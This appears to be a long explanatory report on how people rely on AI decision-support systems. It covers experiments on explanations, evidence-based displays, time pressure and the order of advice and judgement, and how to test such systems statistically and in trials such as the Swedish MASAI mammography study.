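Overall, the type of explanation did not significantly affect participants' accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only text were about seven points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and six points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Participants liked text best and heatmaps least. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

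Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Correct explanations helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong. Participants were about ten points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when the accompanying text was largely true than when they had no explanation. Combining text with a heatmap worked best when the explanation was sound for correct advice and visibly poor for wrong advice, raising accuracy by about six points compared with no explanation.

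A hospital can't ensure that explanations match the advice in every case, but it can measure how often they do. It should have experts rate the explanations for right and wrong diagnoses separately, because a high average rating could hide convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses. Developers who make the explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses may make the system more dangerous.

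### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which users weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they might gain from it (as cited in Kornowicz, 2024, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*). On this view, people will catch more errors if an explanation makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

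The best support for this comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 university students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right about six of them. Students who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw a large language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's 60%. Students were right 55.5% of the time with explanations written by experts, and 47% with probabilities for each answer.

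The language model's explanations helped students tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Students accepted 89% of the correct answers with explanations, compared with 62.5% without them. They also found the right answer to 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5%, but they still missed more than half of these questions. A reader can check an argument about a written question line by line against the question.

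Explanations didn't have this effect on visual puzzles, in which students had to find the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to about 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged but made the students more confident. Another experiment had 100 students and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Accuracy among students with AI support ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant difference between those who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw text, heatmaps or probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes.

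The comparison can't establish that the match between explanation and task caused the difference, because the two tasks also used different AI models. Each group in the larger experiments had only 20 students. Still, the difference is a good reason not to choose an explanation for one task because it worked on another.

People may also ignore an explanation that they could easily check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants first gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and answered again. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one explanation, the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction.

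This test understates how much people read. The researchers admit they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. But participants generally spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means they are least likely to examine the explanation when they and the system have made the same mistake.

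### Showing evidence for several answers

Miller proposes replacing recommendations with evidence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He bases it on how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to narrow the possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each one, whereas a recommendation encourages people to fixate on a single answer. With evaluative AI, a doctor who suspects influenza would ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for pneumonia. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool, which shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin image.

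One way to calculate the evidence is to ask how much more common an observation is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a used car that may have a hidden fault,

weight of evidence = log [P(observation if faulty) / P(observation if sound)]

Suppose 30% of faulty cars have an oil stain but only 10% of sound ones do. The ratio is 3, so a stain has a weight of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, and is evidence of a fault. If 20% of faulty cars and 40% of sound ones have a complete service record, a complete record has a weight of about −0.7 and is evidence against a fault.

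If the two observations are independent among faulty cars and among sound ones, their weights add up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.5. At a base rate of 40%, this raises the odds from 2:3 to 1:1, or a 50% chance of a fault. A mechanic who knows that the oil dripped from another car can ignore the stain and keep the rest of the calculation, which she couldn't do if the system gave her only a single recommendation.

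Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this method on 302 people recruited online. The participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer.

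| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three prices had the best score and took no longer than the others. They also discriminated most, with a gap of 22 points between the first two rows, compared with 8 for people who saw the answer and 5 for those who saw only its evidence. Hiding the answer alone was not enough, because people found it hard to interpret evidence without knowing which price it supported.

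The benefit depends on the model's accuracy, which was only 50% on these questions. Compared with showing the answer, showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and agreement with right answers by about 7. If those changes were the same at other accuracy levels, then by the formula at the start of this section, the design could improve accuracy only when the model is right less than about 76% of the time. The limit would be lower in practice because users had three prices to choose from. A hospital with a 90% accurate system might therefore do worse if it replaced recommendations with evidence.

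Evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price although the correct answer was high, and everyone chose medium.

Kornowicz found no significant improvement in a similar test. His participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. Those in the evaluative group had to press a button to see the evidence for or against, and they made little use of it. Le and colleagues' experiment used only six facts and showed some evidence from the start. Letting users decide what to examine is central to Miller's proposal, but it means they may ignore the evidence altogether.

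The participants in both experiments were lay people, whereas Miller intended the design for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by someone accountable for them. These decision-makers may have more reason to look at the evidence and more knowledge to judge it.

### Specifying the users

If a specification describes the users only as "clinicians", developers can't tell what those users are able to check. The specification should describe the users' role, expertise and authority to overrule the system.

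The role description should include what users know that the software doesn't. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed three doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians said they often had to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, because the measurements weren't enough. One nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some patients. An explanation that compares each reading with the general population could therefore mislead these users. Showing the patient's own trend would give them something to compare with what they see.

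The interviewees wanted evidence for each recommendation, with further detail available if they needed it, and as little extra mental effort as possible. These are useful starting points, but seven people from one unit can't represent intensive care staff in general, and none of them was a consultant, the most senior grade of hospital doctor. People's preferences also don't show which explanation will help them. More than half of the optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' study preferred the scorecard and only 2% preferred a recommendation without an explanation, although they accepted wrong advice least often when they had no explanation.

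Designers should judge users' expertise by their measured performance on the task, since job titles and years of experience can be misleading. Half of the optometrists had more than nine years' experience, yet as a group they were right about only half of the referrals when they worked alone. They knew how to examine eyes, but judging how soon a patient will need surgery is normally a specialist's job.

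Authority matters because the person who reads the explanation may have to convince someone else. One of the intensive care nurses described using a patient's vital signs to question whether the patient still needed a ventilator, so that the team would have to justify continuing. A nurse in that position needs evidence she can show a doctor, while a consultant who can overrule the system alone may need only enough to make up her own mind. If junior staff must always justify disagreeing with the software but never agreeing with it, they may accept advice they doubt.

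Once developers know who will use the system, they can choose an explanation those users can check with the information and time they have. For the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study, text with a heatmap was better than text alone, because they could look at the highlighted area and judge whether the text was right. A receptionist who books urgent appointments couldn't do that, and might be safer with a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor.

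The developer then has to test the explanation on the same kind of users, because results from novices may not apply to experts. For example, asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance in one group but cause underreliance in another. Le and colleagues cite research in which this approach reduced overreliance, but they also cite studies of radiologists who, after making their own judgement, used the advice less even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

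Such a test should record separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. For yes/no decisions, it can also measure d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies both measures to people's own decisions in an experiment where 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some participants worked alone, some had a recommendation, with or without further support, and others had evidence without a recommendation. If an explanation changes only c, people have become more inclined towards one answer but no better at telling the two answers apart.

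If several groups will use the system, the buyer needs test results for each group. The intensive care staff said that the people looking after a patient change often, so a system may pass its test with senior doctors and then be used at night by a newly arrived junior. If the juniors accept too much wrong advice, the hospital needs a more accurate system, explanations they can check, or a rule that they consult someone before acting.

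## Matching advice and explanations to the time available

A doctor may have time to consult a colleague, read an explanation and compare it with the patient when working at a desk, but not while a patient is bleeding. A specification should therefore state how much time users will have as well as who they are.

A deadline leaves the user less time to think for herself. If she sees the advice before she has formed a view, she has little to compare it with. She also has less time to check the advice, so she may read the recommendation and skip the evidence. If she then rejects the advice, she has less time to find a better answer, which lowers her accuracy after a rejection (r in the break-even formula). The advice may also come too late, because software needs time to gather data and the user may decide before it has finished.

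### A time budget

A time budget compares the time available with the time each step takes. A form of support fits only if

reading + checking + deciding + acting ≤ time available

The first-time buyer at a car auction has half a minute left to bid. The designers could show her a flag alone, a flag with a circled oil stain, or a flag with a 120-word written explanation. Suppose she reads four words a second and the other steps take the times below.

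| | Flag alone | Flag and circled stain | Flag and full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 s | 4 s | 32 s |
| Checking against the car | 0 s | 12 s | 25 s |
| Deciding | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Bidding or holding back | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 10 s | 24 s | 65 s |

The user does not have time to read the full explanation. If the software shows it anyway, she will probably read only a line or two, and reasons she hasn't checked may only make a wrong flag more convincing.

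The circled stain fits within the available time on average, but some cars take longer. If her total time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six seconds, she will run out of time on about one car in six. Designers should therefore plan for the slow cases.

They can also move steps out of the half minute. If the software flags cars the evening before, the buyer can read all 120 words at home and needs only a reminder at the auction.

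### Advice first or judgement first

More time helps people reject wrong advice that is shown from the start. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a course. After practising, the participants judged 36 students. They could see an AI's prediction as they decided, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to make the advice wrong.

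Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, most of which the AI got right, they disagreed with it about 10% of the time whatever the limit. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them tell when the AI was wrong, rather than making them more inclined to disagree in general. With so few participants, the trend was only just statistically significant.

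When people decide before seeing the advice, extra time to reconsider can make them more likely to accept it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied how long people had to study a problem before answering and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. Less time to reconsider usually made people less likely to adopt the suggestion, while less time to study the problem had no consistent effect on reliance.

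Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that anchoring may explain both results. People in a hurry stay close to their starting point, whether that is the AI's answer or their own. If so, a deadline makes users more likely to rely too much on the AI when they see its advice first, and too little when they form their own judgement first.

Time pressure also makes specialists rely more on advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, the experts worked under a timer for half of the images. They were more likely to follow the AI when its estimate was close to their own earlier, mistaken one. Under the timer they relied on the AI more overall, but its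 closeness to their earlier estimate mattered less, perhaps because they had too little time to form an opinion that the AI could confirm.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles, using lists of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 100%, a correct but inferior one 50% and a wrong one nothing. The AI averaged 70% and gave a short reason with each recommendation. Half of the conditions included a timer that set a target of 60 seconds per puzzle, with no penalty for overrunning.

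| | No AI | Advice first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score with timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Time per puzzle without timer | 86 s | 76 s | 79 s |
| Time per puzzle with timer | 44 s | 41 s | 55 s |
| Wrong or inferior advice accepted without timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Wrong or inferior advice accepted with timer | – | 59% | 44% |

Without a timer, people got similar results whether they saw the advice before or after making their own judgment. With a timer, those who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who judged first, but they accepted much more bad advice. Their score fell by only three points, perhaps because they also accepted more good advice, while people without AI lost 15 points.

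The better order depends on how much a delay matters. At these average speeds, someone working against the timer for 20 minutes would complete about 29 puzzles with advice first and earn the equivalent of 22 perfect answers. With judgement first, they would complete 22 puzzles and earn the equivalent of 17. An emergency department with a long queue might therefore choose advice first. A team with one patient and a minute to decide gains little from saving 14 seconds, and might prefer judgement first because people then accept bad advice less often.

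Time pressure can affect how people work even after it ends. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked against the timer, they kept working fast without it. Staff may likewise keep skipping checks after a busy period, even though they have time for them. Evaluators who test the same users with and without time pressure may also underestimate its effect.

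### Which users and cases need more time

Some people accept bad advice much more readily than others, and Swaroop and colleagues found that this tendency was fairly stable. They split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half according to how much wrong or inferior advice they accepted. Behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half people would fall into in the last ten. Personality questionnaires did not predict this significantly, so a system would have to learn how reliant each user is from their behaviour.

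The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the more reliant half did not. This is partly a result of how people were grouped, since accepting bad advice less often tends to raise a person's score. But the pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

On hard puzzles with a timer, the half of participants who relied more on advice scored 70% when they made their own judgement first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. These results come from an exploratory analysis of a condition in which people received a random mix of support, and each half had only about two dozen people. If the results hold up, a system could ask for judgement first only on hard cases, and only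 from users who accept too much bad advice.

Making people think first has drawbacks even without a deadline. In an online experiment for *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In three slower designs, participants had to answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

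When the AI was wrong, people given immediate advice identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the slower designs and 49% for people with no AI. Over all the meals, though, immediate advice and the slower designs gave almost the same accuracy, 56% and 57%. From these figures, accuracy on the meals the AI got right must have been about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with the slower designs. This lower accuracy cancelled most of the slower designs' benefit on the meals the AI got wrong.

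The slower designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't. None of the three was significantly better than the others, so a designer who is short of time has no reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would use up all the time the car buyer has.

Another approach is to divide a fixed amount of time unequally between cases. In a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Other groups had the same average time, divided evenly or at random. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without AI.

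The differences appeared when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People given extra time for these cases were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than people whose time was split evenly across cases (36.4%). Those who also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low were right 43.8% of the time. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone may account for the improvement. People who had the same 25 seconds but never saw the AI's answer did much better on these cases and were right 61.8% of the time.

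### Explanations against the clock

A time limit can cancel the benefit of an explanation. In an experiment on detecting fake online reviews, people gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Without time pressure, explanations written by a generative model made them more likely to adopt correct advice and more likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. A 30-second limit removed both benefits. The limit also made people less likely to do either when the explanation instead highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

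The researchers also tried motivating participants with a payment they could lose. People then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice. Those shown highlighted words became more likely to adopt correct advice and no less likely to keep their own correct answers. But the incentive also removed the benefit of the written explanations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. An explanation that suits people who are worried about making a mistake may therefore not suit people who are short of time.

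Participants under the time limit took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without the limit, and so left a third of their time unused. The task was difficult and the participants were not experts, but the result is a reason to be careful with countdown clocks, because a visible clock may reduce users' thinking time more than the deadline itself does.

### Information or a recommendation

When people have time to explore their options, Miller prefers a display that organises information and leaves the decision to the user. In an emergency, a recommendation might be more useful because it takes less time to read. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study of 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner from six American hospital systems, all trained to treat severe injuries.

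The participants worked through 12 simulated cases based on injured children treated at one hospital. In each case, they listened to a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended. Three cases came with no support. In three others, a display summarized the findings as the report went on and marked abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a recommendation about each of the two treatments after the report ended. Each participant was due to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

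The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone made no significant difference. The difference between the two displays was also not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations to the summary improves decisions. Neither display slowed people down.

Many recommendations came too late. Participants often gave their first answer after hearing the ambulance crew's report and the first vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. The table shows what happened in the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation.

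| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Had answered correctly and kept the answer | 88 | 29 |
| Had answered wrongly and kept the answer | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 15 | 1 |
| First answered after it appeared, correctly | 29 | 6 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, first answered wrongly, or ran out of time | 20 | 9 |
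| Total | 306 | 102 |

When participants answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they changed their answer 15 times and kept it 51 times. After a wrong recommendation, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one only twice. Advice this late did little harm but corrected few mistakes. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people with little time to reconsider tend to keep their first answer.

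The recommendations can't explain all of the improvement either. The two displays were identical until the end of the report, yet final answers chosen before then were correct 64% of the time when a recommendation was due and 55% of the time with only the summary. Part of this gap arises because participants later corrected some wrong answers, which removed those answers from the first group, but the 16 corrections were too few to account for all of it. Chance may have played a part, or the cases may have differed in difficulty.

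The summary may have helped people who took the time to use it. With the summary alone, final answers were correct 65% of the time when chosen after the report and 55% when chosen during it. With no support, they were correct 55% of the time when chosen after the report and 56% when chosen during it. Participants chose when to answer, so this comparison can't prove that waiting helped. Several said they used the summary to check their reasoning, because spoken findings are hard to keep track of.

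Mastrianni and colleagues point out that advising earlier has a cost too, because the software has less information at that stage. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. If users who see the advice in time follow it and the rest decide alone, then

gain in team accuracy = share who see it in time × (system's accuracy − users' accuracy)

Suppose users working alone are right 55% of the time. An early recommendation that is right 70% of the time and reaches 90% of them before they decide raises team accuracy by 13.5 points. A later one that reaches only half of them in time would have to be right 82% of the time to raise it as much.

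A signal can also direct users' attention without recommending an action. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a chess study that compared signals directing players' attention with signals naming a move. The attention signals gave experts more than 70% of the benefit of named moves, but they helped less experienced players less. Players also performed worse after following a named move, perhaps because it led to positions they wouldn't have chosen and didn't fully understand. An attention signal takes almost no time to read, but users must still work out what to do, so it suits an expert with a minute better than a novice with ten seconds.

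### When there is little or no time to check

An explanation on demand is useful when deadlines vary, because it takes no time unless the user opens it. But a user in a hurry may leave it closed even when the advice is wrong. The button in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment worked about as well as the other slower designs, but participants never had to choose between reading an explanation and meeting a deadline. When deadlines are short, it is safer to put the one fact most worth checking on the screen from the start.

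Training lets users do some of the checking before the deadline. A buyer who has learned that the software mistakes reflections for oil can dismiss such a flag in a second or two. Rastogi and colleagues' participants had practised on 15 cases with known answers, and they caught nearly half of the planted errors in ten seconds. Because everyone practised, the experiment didn't measure how much practice helped. The practice may also have led participants to trust the AI too much, because the AI was right in about 85% of the practice cases but only 58% of the later ones. Practice cases should contain errors about as often as real cases do.

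If users have no time to check, the software has to meet the accuracy requirement by itself. In the earlier hospital example, the base rate was 2%, the hit rate was 90%, and acting was worthwhile when the risk was at least 20%. The table shows the highest false alarm rate at which using the system is no worse than never acting. The middle row assumes that a hurried nurse misses more real events and rejects fewer false alarms.

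| Time to check | Real alerts acted on | False alarms acted on | Highest acceptable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | 90% | 30% | 22% |
| A little | 80% | 60% | 9.8% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |

When the nurse has no time to check alarms, the acceptable false alarm rate falls by two-thirds. A buyer who tests the software on a quiet ward and then uses it in an emergency room could therefore accept a false alarm rate three times as high as it should be.

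A deadline can lower the accuracy at which advice starts to help, because it makes people worse at deciding alone. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people working without AI scored 66% with no timer and 51% with one. If users followed every recommendation, a system that scored 60% would improve rushed users' results but worsen those of unhurried users.

A system can be better than a rushed person and still not be accurate enough to justify a drastic action. The buyer may then do better to seek more time instead of more accuracy. The software could warn earlier, or its alert could trigger a cautious first step, such as a nurse's visit. Some decisions, including some in missile defence, may not allow either option.

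## Testing a system before it is used

Once a buyer has decided how accurate a system must be, who will use it and how much time they will have, someone has to test whether a particular product meets those requirements. A vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough to show this, because it is an estimate from a limited number of cases and usually describes the software without its users.

### How many cases a test needs

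Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right. Its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar cases, could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. This range is a 95% confidence interval. If many testers each drew 100 cases and calculated a range this way, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true accuracy. A buyer who requires at least 85% accuracy therefore can't accept the system on this evidence. If the system got 360 of 400 cases right, the range would be about 87% to 93%, and the buyer could accept it. Halving the range's width takes about four times as many cases.

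The shortest test that can support a claim is one with no errors. To claim an accuracy of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the tester needs a run of correct answers so long that a system with exactly 95% accuracy would manage it less than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59. If the tester allows one error, the test needs 93 cases, and if she allows two, it needs 124. The longer tests are less likely to reject a good system. A system that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 cases right. The tester has to set the number of cases and permitted errors beforehand, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass systems that should fail.

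The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb that a system with no errors in n cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testing for serious errors takes the largest samples because those errors have to be rare. Suppose a buyer can tolerate an ordinary error in 5% of cases and considers another kind of error 100 times as bad. The second kind must occur in at most 0.05% of cases to do no more total harm than the first, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 6,000 test cases with no error of that kind.

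Missed events are even harder to test for, because a system can only miss an event when one occurs. Showing a hit rate of at least 95% requires 59 events without a miss. At a base rate of 2%, the tester must collect about 2,950 cases to get 59 events. The tester can save time by adding events from elsewhere, but must then recalculate the positive predictive value for the real base rate.

These numbers also hold only if the cases are independent. A thousand hourly scores from 50 patients provide less evidence than one score from each of a thousand patients, because a system that misjudges a patient at noon will probably misjudge him again at one o'clock. With 20 scores per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the thousand scores provide about as much evidence as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 95, independent scores.

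### Past cases and silent running

The cheapest test runs the system on past cases from the place where people will use it. Years of records may contain enough rare events to estimate the hit rate, and they show the local base rate. The University of Michigan's first study of Epic's sepsis model used this method. Past cases can't show what people will do with the output, or whether the data will arrive in the form the software requires during live use. Some decisions, including many about military plans, have no ground truth to compare the output against.

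Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how badly a test on past cases can mislead. Their model, built at a Toronto children's hospital, used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a randomly chosen fifth of their original images, the model gave an obstructed kidney a higher score than an unobstructed one 90% of the time.

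They then ran the model silently for several months. A research team recorded its predictions for new patients, but the doctors treating those patients did not see the predictions. The model's performance fell from 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But when the researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the figure rose only to 51%. The file format caused most of the problem. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 91% in a second silent trial, with 711 kidneys. The original test could not have revealed the fault, because its images came from the same collection as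 the training images.

Silent running can reveal other practical problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using it to measure how often data are missing, how long the software takes and how often it is run on patients it was not designed for. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team that tested chest X-ray software this way and used the results to choose the software's settings before any radiologist saw the output.

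Silent running can't show whether the advice improves anyone's decisions, and there is no agreed way to do it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such tests in health care, so a buyer who hears that a product has passed one should ask how long the test lasted and who could see the output.

### Simulation with the intended users

A simulation is the first stage at which people act on the system's advice. Evaluators recruit people from the group that will use the system, give them realistic cases with known answers, and impose the deadlines they will face at work. Each participant should also work through some cases without the system, for comparison.

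For every case, evaluators should record the advice, the final decision, the time taken and, where the work allows it, what the person would have decided before seeing the advice. They can then calculate team accuracy and how often people accepted correct and wrong advice. They can also check whether the advice arrived in time. It often arrived too late in Mastrianni and colleagues' simulation with trauma doctors.

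It is harder to measure how people respond to a system's errors when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to observe. If 30 nurses each work through 20 cases with a system that is 95% accurate, they will see about 30 wrong recommendations in total. If they accept 15 of these, their true rate of accepting wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the range is wider if some nurses are much more trusting than others. The evaluators could plant extra errors, but participants would soon learn to distrust the system and might catch more errors than they would at work. Recruiting more nurses instead avoids this problem but costs more.

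Simulations can include emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. However, participants know that someone is watching and that no patient will suffer, and a session of a few hours can't reproduce the habits that form over months. Evaluators have good reason to halt deployment if users accept too much wrong advice in a simulation, but they still need evidence from real work if users do well.

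### MASAI and its margin

A controlled trial assigns real cases at random to current practice or to the new system. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women, software called Transpara first scored the images from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the score, along with marks on suspicious areas if it was 8 or higher, and decided whether to call the woman back.

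The main risk was that fewer readings would mean more missed cancers. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there was no next screening. They would accept at most 20% more interval cancers than under standard reading (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

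This limit is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the organisers will accept in return for some other benefit, which here was less work for radiologists. A system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial can easily fail to detect a large loss.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts behind them.

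| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI procedure passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Telegraph India reported a 12% reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

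The result was also close to the margin. By the usual approximation for such ratios, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20. The organisers have to fix the margin in advance, since otherwise nobody could tell whether they picked 20% because the interval ended at 18%. Lång and colleagues published theirs in 2023, before the two-year follow-up was over.

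Someone also has to decide whether the harm to patients that the margin allows is acceptable. At the standard rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra per 100,000 women, while the benefit was 44% fewer readings. Weighing the two is the same kind of judgement as setting a threshold for acting on an alert.

A stricter margin needs a much larger trial. If the true rate of interval cancers were 1.76 per 1,000 under both procedures, a trial would need about 540,000 women to have an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, and about two million with a 10% margin. Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to be enough for an 80% chance. By the same approximation, their chance would have been only about 23% if the rates were equal, so they presumably expected AI to do better than standard reading.

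The higher hit rate was statistically significant, but it overstates the improvement. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found later, and others might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the hit rate. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses covered overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

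MASAI tested one version of one product, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with older machines or less experienced radiologists can't assume the same result. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

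### Users, time and subgroups

MASAI's interim analysis of 80,000 women shows why evaluators should look at what people did with the output as well as the final result. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of images, and the researchers told radiologists to call those women back unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back 189 of the 490 flagged women, and 136 of those called back had cancer. The flags were therefore correct in at least 28% of cases, and the flags that radiologists accepted were correct in 72%. Only follow-up could show how many of the other 301 women had a cancer that the software had caught and the radiologist had dismissed.

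The trial by Lång and colleagues did not measure decision time. They counted 36,886 fewer readings and estimated that this saved about 740 hours, assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. If radiologists take longer when they know there will be no second reader, the real saving is smaller. Evaluators of a system for urgent decisions must measure decision time, and should report the slowest times as well as the average.

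A system can also work badly for one group even when its overall result is good. In MASAI, AI-supported reading had a higher hit rate even for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see (71.1% against 60%; Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the results differed between ethnic groups.

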